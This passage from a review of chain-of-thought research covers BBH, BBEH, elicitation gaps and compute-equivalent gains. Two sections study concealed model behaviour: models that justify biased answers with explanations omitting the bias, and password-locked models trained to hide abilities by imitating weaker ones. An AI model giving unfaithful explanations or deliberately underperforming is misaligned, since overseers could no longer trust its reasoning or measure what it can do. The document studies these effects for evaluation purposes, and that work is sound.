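They also tested the model on MultiArith with worked exemplars from the wrong task, everyday common-sense questions whose answers end in a multiple-choice letter. Accuracy was only 27.0%. The same model scored 78.7% with no exemplars, so the unsuitable ones must have kept it from using a skill it already had. The low score is therefore not evidence that the model has to learn arithmetic methods from the prompt.

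One objection is that OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and this training might have included step-by-step solutions. Kojima and colleagues reply that the sentence "Let's think step by step" also helped the original GPT-3 and PaLM. It raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score on MultiArith from 25.5% to 66.1%. This PaLM test used school mathematics, not the shuffled-objects task, so it doesn't fully answer the objection for that task.

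### Reasoning without any prompt for it

Even "Let's think step by step" is a hint, and Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, left it out and changed only how they chose the model's output. Language models usually generate text by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position. Wang and Zhou instead started from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued greedily from each.

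Asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, PaLM 2 gave a greedy answer that he was born in an odd year. Two of the alternative openings led the model to write that he was born in 1964, and then that this is an even year. The model could produce the birth year, but its most probable response skipped the step that would have used it.

Wang and Zhou chose among the ten continuations without looking at the correct answers. For each one, they measured how much more probable each token of the final answer was than the next most probable token, then picked the continuation with the largest average gap. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the chosen continuation contained written steps.

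Under greedy decoding, accuracy on the birth-year questions stayed flat as PaLM 2 models grew. With the new method, it was almost perfect in the larger models. On GSM8K, the new method raised the largest PaLM 2's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%. In both cases, the models had a skill that greedy decoding didn't use.

The gains were much smaller on tasks from BBH. The table shows the accuracy of the largest PaLM 2, in per cent. Wang and Zhou used the original BBH questions for web of lies with five statements. They generated 100 new questions for each of the other versions of web of lies and for each level of arithmetic.

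| Task | Greedy decoding | Chosen from ten continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Web of lies, 3 statements | 76.0 | 87.0 |
| Web of lies, 4 statements | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| Web of lies, 5 statements | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Multistep arithmetic, easiest level | 39.0 | 56.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic, hardest level | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Object counting | 36.0 | 39.2 |
| Sports understanding | 58.8 | 58.0 |

On the original web of lies questions, the method gained only 4 points and left the model not far above guessing. The model wrote out steps on this task but lost track of who was truthful as the number of statements grew. In arithmetic, it tended to calculate from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. It generally solved problems that took one or two steps but began to struggle at three.

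Wang and Zhou conclude that the BBH exemplars play a larger "teaching" role than exemplars for school mathematics. They say the web of lies exemplars teach the model to record each person's status explicitly. This is the strongest evidence for teaching on a task that did not improve with scale, because it identifies what the model did wrong without the exemplars.

However, a low score could mean that the search missed a skill the model has. The search can find a good solution only if it starts with one of the ten most probable first tokens, and the confidence measure may then pick a different solution. On harder arithmetic, accuracy improved only when the researchers considered more first tokens. The model also did well on problems with three statements, so it could do part of the procedure and may have needed the exemplars mainly to apply it consistently.

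Sports understanding, which asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, separates knowledge from method more clearly. One exemplar from January 2022 states that João Moutinho plays soccer, that the NFC championship is part of American football, and that a sentence combining them is therefore implausible. With exemplars like this, PaLM 540B scored 95.4%. They show how to check a sentence, but the facts about each new player and event have to come from the model. PaLM 2 scored only 58% when it had to find its own procedure, but because it is a different model, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the exemplars.

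### Triggering the steps from inside the model

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) changed the model's internal values directly. (This is a different He from the one who led *Ceiling of a Task*.) They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's internal values as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment.

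The researchers compared these features when the model had to answer GSM8K questions at once and when a prompt asked for steps. They selected features that differed between the two prompts and that improved accuracy when artificially raised. They then told the model to answer directly, without explanations, and raised these features only while it produced its first token.

In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one feature was enough to make the model write out steps despite the instruction. In one example, the most probable first token changed from an answer-like symbol to "Let", a common way to begin an explanation. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% when the prompt asked for steps.

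The test set that the study labels BBH contains only one task, logical deduction with three objects. The table shows accuracy on that task, in per cent.

| Model | Answers at once | Feature raised | Prompt asks for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 39.6 | 66.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 83.2 | 88.4 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.6 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
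| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

Raising the features helped five of the six models. Of those five, the Llama and Qwen models improved less than they did with a prompt that asked for steps. The two Gemma models improved more than they did with the prompt, though the difference was only 0.4 points in the larger one. Neither condition included worked examples, so the models must have learned how to solve these questions in training.

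He and colleagues also lowered 25 such features in Qwen3 4B while it wrote out its steps. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on logical deduction, although the model wrote about as much as before. This suggests that the features contribute to the reasoning and not just to the length of the output, but lowering 25 features could also damage the model more generally. Accuracy didn't fall on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but this is weak evidence against general damage. The model scored only 18.8% on it to begin with, and a length limit had probably cut off most of its responses, since they were uniformly about 510 tokens long.

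The feature is more like a switch than a measure of skill. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was more active when the prompt asked for steps, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.14). Its activity didn't predict whether the answer was right.

These results are weak evidence about the tasks on which scores stayed flat with scale in 2022. Logical deduction was not one of those tasks, and the largest Flan-PaLM gained less than a point on it from writing steps. The six models are also much newer, and their training may have included many worked solutions, so PaLM may not have had a feature like the one that triggers steps in Llama 3.1.

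### Do the written steps produce the answer?

All of these tests assume that the model's answer depends on the steps it writes. Turpin and colleagues (2023) questioned this by building a bias into prompts for BBH tasks. They found that models gave biased answers and justified them with reasons that did not mention the bias. This account comes from Cohen and Cohen, who cite the study as evidence that a model can write a plausible but incorrect explanation for a biased answer, but give no scores.

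Suppose the answer to every worked example is option A, and the model then picks A for a new question where B is correct. If its explanation discusses only the content of the question, it leaves out the pattern that influenced the choice. The model may have settled on A early and written reasons to fit, or the pattern may have distorted one of the steps, which then led to A. The explanation is incomplete in both cases, but in the second the steps did produce the answer.

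The finding is therefore compatible with real gains from written steps. Justifying a guess afterwards can't make it more likely to be correct, so it can't explain the large gains on web of lies. In the mathematics experiments with LaMDA and PaLM, steps written after the answer didn't help either. The bias result matters more for tasks such as judging sarcasm, where a model can often pick an answer without steps and then find reasons for it.

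Cohen and Cohen examined single steps in the sports task, including one that compares the player's sport with the sport of the action. They removed the player's sport from the inputs listed for this step, which should have made the comparison impossible, but accuracy stayed about the same (98.4%, against 97.4% before). The model could still read the player's sport in the text above that step.

They then ran this step separately, showing the model only the listed input. Its result matched the earlier one just 57% of the time. But when the model continued the solution from this new result, it often repeated the comparison with the full text in view, and final accuracy was again 97.4%. A written step can thus depend on information it doesn't mention, and the model can correct a bad step later.

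Such hidden dependence seems uncommon in the language tasks. Cohen and Cohen ran 25 steps from 12 of these tasks in isolation, and only three showed a statistically clear change in the rest of the solution. Negation in boolean expressions was the clearest case among the algorithmic steps they tested. The tests could have missed smaller effects. They also used a 2024 model, so they don't show how PaLM or Codex used their steps.

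### What the models may have learned in training

A skill that needs no demonstration in the prompt must come from training. Memorised test answers do not explain the gains well, because a model that had memorised an answer should have been able to give it immediately. The models more likely learned general procedures from similar text. Wang and Zhou found correct solutions more often on tasks that are probably common in training data, such as school mathematics, than on artificial ones such as web of lies. Kojima and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-3 and PaLM published too little about their training data for others to examine this properly.

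Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning included many examples with written reasoning, so some of its gains on BBH may come from that tuning, in addition to whatever the exemplars taught. The tuning can't fully explain the gains on web of lies, since PaLM without that tuning improved there too.

Instruction tuning can itself draw out a skill that a model already has. The largest PaLM 2 model scored 67.8% on GSM8K after instruction tuning. Before tuning, the same model scored 63.2% with Wang and Zhou's decoding method, so it already had most of the ability.

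The suggestion that training on code helped Codex is plausible but poorly supported. Schaeffer and colleagues cite only one study for it, on commonsense tasks, and didn't test it themselves. Codex, InstructGPT and PaLM came from two companies and differed in many ways besides the amount of code in their training, including how their developers tuned them.

Codex's large gains on algorithmic tasks are consistent with its having learned step-by-step procedures from programs, but Flan-PaLM showed the same pattern, so the pattern isn't specific to models trained mainly on code. A proper test would be to train two models of the same size on the same amount of text, with a larger share of code for one, and compare their BBH scores with and without written steps.

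## Does the finding hold for later models?

Thirteen of fourteen models from 2023 and 2024 scored higher on BBH when they wrote out their steps. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave each model the questions twice, once telling it to answer immediately and once telling it to reason step by step, with no exemplars in either prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy for six of the models.

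| Model | At once | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.9 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.8 | 78.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.5 | 84.6 |

Across the fourteen models, accuracy averaged 50% without reasoning steps and 66% with them. Accuracy on immediate answers had improved little since 2022. The largest models of that year averaged between 52% and 57% without steps, and only GPT-4o and Qwen 2 72B did better than that in these tests. The comparison is rough because the 2022 prompts included three exemplars.

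Models no longer need around 100 billion parameters to gain from written steps. Llama 2 7B lost 2 points with steps, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size and came out a year later, gained 17. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the necessary size is still shrinking, partly because developers now fine-tune models to write out their reasoning.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by February 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BBH, far above the average human rater and close to the best one. These scores left little room to tell new models apart, and BBH disappeared from developers' reports. Researchers still use its questions for other purposes. For example, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the shuffled-objects task because each solution must keep track of who holds what, which makes faulty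 reasoning easy to spot.

### What a score above 90% is worth

Some BBH questions have shortcuts. In the geometric shapes task, the model reads a list of drawing commands and names the shape they produce. Kazemi and colleagues found that the answer is a triangle whenever the list has three L commands, which draw straight lines. A model can get these questions right by counting the letter L, without working out where any line goes. Kazemi and colleagues describe no other shortcuts, so it is unclear how many other tasks have one.

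The questions are also short, averaging about 700 characters (a little over 100 words), and most need only a few steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 94% of three-step questions but only 36% of fifty-step ones. A high BBH score is therefore weak evidence that a model can carry out long calculations.

Flawed questions, by contrast, can make a model's score lower than it should be. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several models 200 questions from each of three BBH tasks and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They found nine questions in object counting that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly written, and none in logical deduction or navigate. The true number could be higher, because the method misses any flawed question for which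 every model gave the stored answer.

Nine questions out of 200 is 4.5%, almost half the gap between 90% and a perfect score. Tasks that depend on language may have more such questions. The same researchers found problems with up to 30% of the questions in reading-comprehension tests outside BBH.

Many of the remaining errors are real, however. After removing the flawed questions from fifteen older tests, including the three BBH tasks, Vendrow and colleagues found that on most of the tests, no model they tried answered every question correctly. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports a similar result for reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. These models failed on newly generated problems in counting, logic and travel planning that are easy for people, sometimes even when they could solve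 a problem with the same logic described differently. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested in both studies.

Contamination is harder to assess because the BBH questions and answers have been public since 2022, so later models may have seen them in training. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address this. Memorised answers can't easily explain the 20 points GPT-4o gained from writing out steps, just as they can't easily explain the 2022 gains. But a model could also have learned worked solutions, which would mainly raise its score when it writes out steps.

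Tests with new questions avoid the problem of memorisation. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) uses a program to generate puzzles similar to the shuffled-objects task. In one version, three people stand in a line and swap places up to ten times, and the question is whether one of them is now to the left or right of another. With written steps, Llama 3 70B answered between 72% and 90% of these questions correctly after one to ten swaps. Guessing would give 50%, so at least this part of the skill was not memorised from BBH.

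### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi and colleagues responded to the high scores by building BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which replaces each of the 23 BBH tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. Each task has 200 questions, except for the pronoun task, which has 120. The questions are about six times as long as those in BBH, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote answers about seven times as long as its answers to BBH.

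In the new shuffled-objects task, dancers trade partners. Some trades have names, such as "Action 1", and the text later states only that Action 1 repeats, so the model has to look back to find out who traded. Multistep arithmetic now uses invented operations defined in the question. The original hyperbaton task required only knowing the normal order of English adjectives, while the new one describes a variant of English whose adjective order the model has to infer from examples.

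To make the tasks harder, the researchers tested them on two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental reasoning model, and revised or replaced each task until both models scored below 70%. They call this method semi-adversarial because they mostly looked only at the scores, not at how the models reached their answers.

Boolean expressions was one of the exceptions. Making the expressions longer had little effect on the score, and the researchers found that the model was rewriting each expression as a line of Python and evaluating that. So they replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which the model has to classify as true or false before it can evaluate the expression.

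Because of this method, low scores at launch were partly by design. Some of the difficulty may also be specific to the two Gemini models. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that most of the tasks were also hard for other models.

The main BBEH score is a harmonic mean, which penalises a model heavily for its weakest tasks. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. The researchers add 1 to every score first, because a harmonic mean can't be calculated when a score is zero. At launch, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a harmonic mean of 9.8%, and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, had 44.8%. The best average scores over all questions were 23.9% for general-purpose models and 54.2% for reasoning models.

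The choice of average can change the ranking. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, had an ordinary average of about 35% across the tasks, well above any general-purpose model. Its harmonic mean was 6.8%, lower than that of two general-purpose models, because it scored close to zero on several tasks.

All of these models could write out their steps, so their low scores differ from the 2022 result, which came from answer-only prompting. The table shows percentage accuracy on the tasks that replaced the six with flat scaling.

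| Flat BBH task | BBEH replacement | Guessing | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | Longer version, in which some people's honesty may stay unknown | 5.5 | 14.5 | 29.5 | 43.0 |
| Navigate | Moving around maps with objects at each point | 5.2 | 14.0 | 37.0 | 48.5 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Long expressions with invented operations | 0.0 | 5.5 | 46.5 | 73.0 |
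| Tracking shuffled objects | Much longer version with repeated actions | 14.3 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 49.5 |
| Formal fallacies | Logic puzzles with distracting clues | 15.4 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 67.5 |
| Translation error detection | Working out the rules of an unfamiliar language | 0.0 | 15.5 | 19.5 | 17.0 |

On the new shuffled-objects task, GPT-4o scored no better than guessing even though it could write steps, while o3-mini got half of the questions right. This gap resembles the 2022 contrast between answering immediately and writing steps, but here the two scores come from different models. Longer reasoning may explain much of the gap, but other differences in training may too.

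DeepSeek R1 scored below chance on this task and on the logic puzzles. Kazemi and colleagues found that scores below chance mostly came from models that couldn't finish within the output length they could handle. The models' text began to break down, and they never gave a final answer.

Scores have since risen a lot. In May 2026, the highest score on LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* page, which collects published results, was 74.4%, for Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. The best ordinary average at launch was 54.2%. The 74.4% is probably also an ordinary average, because the page lists the older Gemma 3 27B at 19.3%, which matches that model's ordinary average at launch and not its harmonic mean of 4.9%. The page listed only nine models, so others may have scored higher.

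*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) still describes the strongest models' scores on BBEH as modest. That was accurate in early 2025, but a 31-billion-parameter model's score of 74.4% suggests that BBEH is becoming easier for models, as BBH did.

### Which kinds of task gain from written steps?

BBH is a small sample of tasks, and its makers chose some of them because they could be solved well in written steps. Sprague and colleagues looked for a broader pattern in the papers from three 2024 conferences. Of 4,642 papers, 110 compared chain-of-thought prompting with immediate answers on the same model and dataset. They contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper reported several prompts of either kind, the researchers used the best one of that kind.

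The average gain from chain-of-thought prompting was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Accuracy in these three categories averaged 45.5% without chain-of-thought and 56.9% with it. In the other categories, it averaged 56.1% without and 56.8% with. BBH gained the most among datasets outside the three categories, but only because the researchers had classed it as mixed, even though most of its tasks involve algorithms, arithmetic or logic.

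They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with the same fourteen models, which gave the averages below, in per cent.

| Type of task | At once | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic (including BBH) | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning about everyday language and situations | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

Even the gain on knowledge questions came mostly from mathematics. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. The effect outside mathematics and symbolic tasks isn't always zero, though. Of the 182 model-dataset pairs in the last three rows of the table, 59 showed a statistically significant gain, 26 of them on MMLU or its harder successor.

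The pattern agrees with most of the earlier BBH results, in which chain-of-thought prompting helped the largest Flan-PaLM most on tasks with a definite procedure and lowered its scores on several that need a judgement about language. Sprague and colleagues point out that the navigate task looks like a test of spatial reasoning but mainly requires counting steps. The Boolean expressions task fits the pattern less well, because it is purely symbolic and yet chain-of-thought prompting lowered Flan-PaLM's score on it.

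To find out why chain-of-thought prompting helps on symbolic tasks, the researchers separated planning a solution from carrying it out. For school mathematics, the model first wrote a Python program to solve each problem. It then either gave the answer immediately or worked through the program step by step. In a third condition, the researchers ran the program on a computer.

Having a plan accounted for little of the gain on many of the datasets. Accuracy rose much more when the model also worked through the plan in writing, and was usually highest when the computer did the calculation. Written steps seem to help mainly by letting a model keep track of intermediate results, which supports the serial-computation account.

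Reasoning models show a similar pattern on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), where longer reasoning has not removed the difference between tasks with a procedure and tasks that call for judgement. Compared with GPT-4o, o3-mini gained most on tasks that involve counting, planning, arithmetic and algorithms. Both models scored 54% on a task about causes. o3-mini scored lower than GPT-4o on sarcasm (24.0% against 38.5%) and on choosing the funniest caption for a cartoon (16.0% against 23.0%).

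### What a request for steps does now

In 2022, a model given only a question usually gave a short answer, and experimenters had to prompt it to write steps. By 2024, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out their reasoning on such problems without being asked, as Sprague and colleagues note. To get immediate answers, the researchers had to tell the models to answer at once, and they then checked that the answer came near the start of the output. Omitting the chain-of-thought prompt is therefore no longer enough to measure how a model scores without steps.

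Exemplars and exact wording also matter less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that traditional worked exemplars did little for the Qwen2.5 models, whose reasoning may already be better than that in the exemplars. Sprague and colleagues tried four ways of asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step and found little difference between them on average, whereas in 2022 the choice of phrase made a large difference.

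Asking reasoning models for steps may not help, and may make them perform worse. Vendrow and colleagues left the request out when they tested such models, and they mention that OpenAI advises against it in its guide to o1. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes tests on tasks from cognitive psychology in which adding chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' performance and lowered other models' performance by less. This account is second-hand, gives no scores, and does not cover the BBH tasks.

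How long a model reasons can matter more than whether the prompt asks it to reason. In an example from the same guide, ChatGPT-5 miscounted the references in a document after reasoning for less than five seconds, but counted them correctly in another conversation after reasoning for about 400 seconds. The guide therefore recommends telling such models to think hard and giving them a larger reasoning budget. A single pair of conversations is weak evidence, but it shows how a model that reasons by default can still do poorly because it reasons too little.

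Asking for steps can still make a difference for models without this training, but the effect can fade during a conversation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models had to look up the values of words in a list and keep a running total over many turns. The researchers added "Think step by step before answering" to the prompt, along with worked examples. After a few turns, the models stopped writing steps and copied the format of their own earlier answers, which had in effect become answer-only exemplars. Leaving the written steps in the conversation prevented this. Reasoning models followed the instructions without this change.

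### Can newer models solve the flat tasks at once?

A proper test would forbid written steps and report each of the six flat tasks separately. Sprague and colleagues tested models without written steps, but their overall BBH scores combine all the tasks. GPT-4o's average without steps is well above guessing, but so were the averages of the 2022 models, which still failed several tasks, so the average can't show whether performance on web of lies or multistep arithmetic improved.

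Rezaee and colleagues provide more direct evidence on shuffled objects. In the version closest to the BBH task, three people, each holding an apple, a banana or nothing, swap what they hold. When not asked for steps, Llama 3 70B answered every question correctly after one swap, 58% after two and 38% after three. Its accuracy stayed between 24% and 38% for four to nine swaps, and guessing would give 33%. Each figure is based on 50 questions, so the results from three swaps onwards are all consistent with guessing. The BBH example with Alice, Bob and Claire also has three swaps, so a strong open model from 2024 would probably still have failed such questions without steps.

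In the version where people change places in a line, GPT-4o scored between 96% and 100% for every number of swaps from one to ten, whether or not the prompt asked for steps. GPT-4o probably wrote out its steps even when not asked to, as models of that generation usually do, though it may have done the tracking in a single pass. The result is evidence about immediate answers only if the model was prevented from reasoning in writing.

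The same problem affects some tests that claim to remove reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) made reasoning models skip their usual long thinking section. When a question counted as solved if any of several attempts was right, the models matched or beat the usual method as the number of attempts grew, and used far fewer tokens. But they apparently still wrote out a solution before the answer, so the study compares short written reasoning with long written reasoning, while the 2022 experiment compared written reasoning with none.

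Some newer models do well on related problems without writing out steps. Llama 3.3 70B did so on logical deduction, but that task was not one of the six on which performance stayed flat with scale in 2022. Models now largely solve those six tasks when they can write out steps. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026 on them without steps, so it is still unknown whether the best current models could solve them by answering immediately.

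## What does the result say about elicitation gaps and missing capability?

Whether a model can solve web of lies depends on what the tester lets it do before it answers. Flan-PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 48.4% when it had to answer immediately and 89.6% when it wrote out its steps. Both scores are accurate, so a claim about whether the model can do the task is incomplete without the test conditions.

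A claim about capability must specify a model, a task and an elicitation budget. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, sampling or fine-tuning that a tester uses to get the model's best performance. The budget lists the allowed methods and limits the resources they can take. The model's capability relative to that budget is its highest score under any allowed method. A test's elicitation gap is that highest score minus the score the test measured. Relative to the budget, a capability is missing if the model fails under every allowed method.

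If the elicitation budget includes only the two BBH prompts, the 62-billion-parameter model's capability on web of lies is 89.6%, and the answer-only test understates it by 41 points, which is the elicitation gap. The 8-billion-parameter model's best score is 51.6%, about the same as guessing, so it lacks the capability under this budget. A larger budget might change that conclusion. On the navigate task, a little extra training with a different objective raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM above that of the ordinary 540-billion-parameter version.

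One successful method is enough to prove that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. When all the methods tried have failed, another might still work, so later work can overturn a finding that a capability is missing. Trying more methods cannot overturn a genuine success, because it can raise the best score but never lower it.

However, picking the best of many scores makes a lucky success more likely. On 250 yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses independently under each of 20 prompts will score about 56% on its best one. A tester can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to measure the score.

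*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. The paper adds that showing that a model lacks a capability is difficult, because a prompt that works may be hard to find.

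### Three readings of the BBH result

The models may already have had the skill, and the answer-only prompts may have elicited it poorly. The identical weights under both prompts support this explanation, as does the fact that a hint containing no method was sometimes enough. For example, "Let's think step by step" raised text-davinci-002 well above chance on shuffled objects. But PaLM 2 gained little on web of lies when Wang and Zhou elicited its written solutions without exemplars.

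The failure of small models fits this reading, because no prompt can draw out a skill that training never produced. It also narrows the claim, since if the 8-billion-parameter model fails under the better prompt too, there is no evidence that the answer-only test underestimated its ability.

One could also read the two prompts as testing two different systems, because writing out steps gives a model extra forward passes before it answers. Someone who fails a long multiplication in their head and then solves it on paper hasn't shown that the mental test was wrong. But the model wrote every token itself, without outside help, and language models ordinarily run by writing one token after another, so forcing an immediate answer is arguably the more artificial condition.

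Small models got the same extra passes and usually gained nothing. Extra computation is therefore not enough by itself.

The exemplars may also have taught the model how to solve the tasks. On web of lies, they seem to have supplied a method more than they prompted the model to use one it already had, and PaLM 2's small gain without exemplars supports this reading. However, Codex did nearly as well on average with illogical exemplars.

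Small models failed even with the same exemplars. The exemplars may still have taught larger models how to do the tasks, but the failures mean that this teaching worked only for models that could already do most of what it required, such as using one statement to judge the next.

The balance between these readings probably varies by task. The evidence that PaLM already had the skill is strongest for shuffled objects, and the evidence that the exemplars taught it is strongest for web of lies. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a test should allow, which depends on its purpose. A tester who wants to know what users could get from PaLM should allow both exemplars and written steps. A tester who wants to know what PaLM had learned before anyone showed it a solution should leave out the exemplars. A tester who wants to know how much a model can work out without leaving a readable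 trace should forbid written steps, so the flat answer-only score was the right measurement for that purpose.

### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it can miss an ability that a little training would bring out. Testers rarely know which abilities a model has, so it is hard to check how well fine-tuning finds them. To get around this, Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities on purpose, training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score with it.

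Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long responses, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one kind of problem often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had hidden each kind behind a different password.

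One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so training on it must have brought out an ability the model already had. This argument is weaker for the BBH exemplars. The method for web of lies fits in one worked solution, so a large gain from three solutions could come from the model learning the method from them.

Fine-tuning did not always fully recover the hidden performance. Training the models on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised their performance above Llama's but often left it far below the hidden level, however many solutions were used. Reinforcement learning, which used no solutions and only checked whether each answer was correct, recovered most of the hidden performance in coding. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it produced few correct answers to reward.

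Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the abilities they hid in models may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones, since they had recently trained the models to use them. In a small test with 18-million-parameter models, abilities locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to recover as abilities locked afterwards, though the amount was still small.

### Fine-tuning to predict when a flat curve will rise

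In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to look for signs of an ability in models that still score at chance. They tested OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points during training, on GSM8K, MMLU and two other benchmarks. With a few examples in the prompt, the weaker models scored near chance. After fine-tuning on the task, some of these models scored above chance, and more fine-tuning data extended the improvement to still weaker models.

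Snell and colleagues describe accuracy with the formula A × max(E − L, 0) + B. L is the model's loss on its training text, which falls as models improve, and B is roughly the chance level. Accuracy stays at B until the loss drops below E, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope A. The point of emergence depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, roughly as E = k(log D)^α + C. They fitted these curves to the 3-billion-parameter models, then set D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when prompting alone would begin to work.

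The predictions came within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true point on all four benchmarks. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute needed for emergence, but it needed about half on the other two benchmarks.

This kind of test could distinguish between tasks that look equally flat under prompting. If a few hundred examples raise a model above chance on one task but not on another, the model is probably closer to having the ability the first task requires. The researchers didn't test any of the six flat BBH tasks. Their range would also have been too short to cover the step from 62 to 540 billion parameters in the PaLM models, which multiplied training compute by almost nine.

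Some of the improvement from fine-tuning is trivial, because the model learns which answers are common. For example, always giving the most frequent training answer scores 2.6% on GSM8K. Snell and colleagues leave open why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. It may bring out an ability that the weaker model already has, or it may speed up a change that further training would have produced later. Successful predictions are compatible with both explanations.

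### How large is a gap in training compute?

A ten-point gain can be trivial on one benchmark and large on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) makes gains comparable by converting each one into training compute. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score using some method, and a model without the method would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

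On GSM8K, PaLM with 62 billion parameters improved more from writing out steps than from growing to 540 billion parameters. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, so writing out steps was equivalent to increasing training compute about ninefold. On joining the last letters of words, PaLM with 8 billion parameters improved more from steps than from growing to 540 billion, a gain equivalent to more than 67 times the training compute. Writing the steps increased the compute needed for each answer by up to ten times. Most of the other methods studied, including web browsing and checking many candidate solutions, had gains equivalent to more than five times the training compute, and fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

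Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's experiments, so many of the numbers are only lower bounds. They found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting with a more recent set of models. They also warn that a high figure may mean only that extra training compute barely improves the score.

That warning applies to the flat tasks. On web of lies, Flan-PaLM with 62 billion parameters and written steps beat the 540-billion version without them, so the gain is at least 8.7. If answer-only accuracy stayed near 50% at every scale, no amount of compute would close the gap and the gain would be infinite. On multistep arithmetic, the 62-billion model got three of 250 questions right with steps and the 540-billion model got one right without them. By the same rule, the gain is again at least 8.7, although neither model could do the task. Accuracy scores are therefore more informative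 than the gain on flat tasks.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Reasoning models have renewed the question of whether a method adds an ability or brings out one the model already has. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

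*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with their base models using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the 1% to 60% would greatly improve single-attempt accuracy on a problem the model could already solve.

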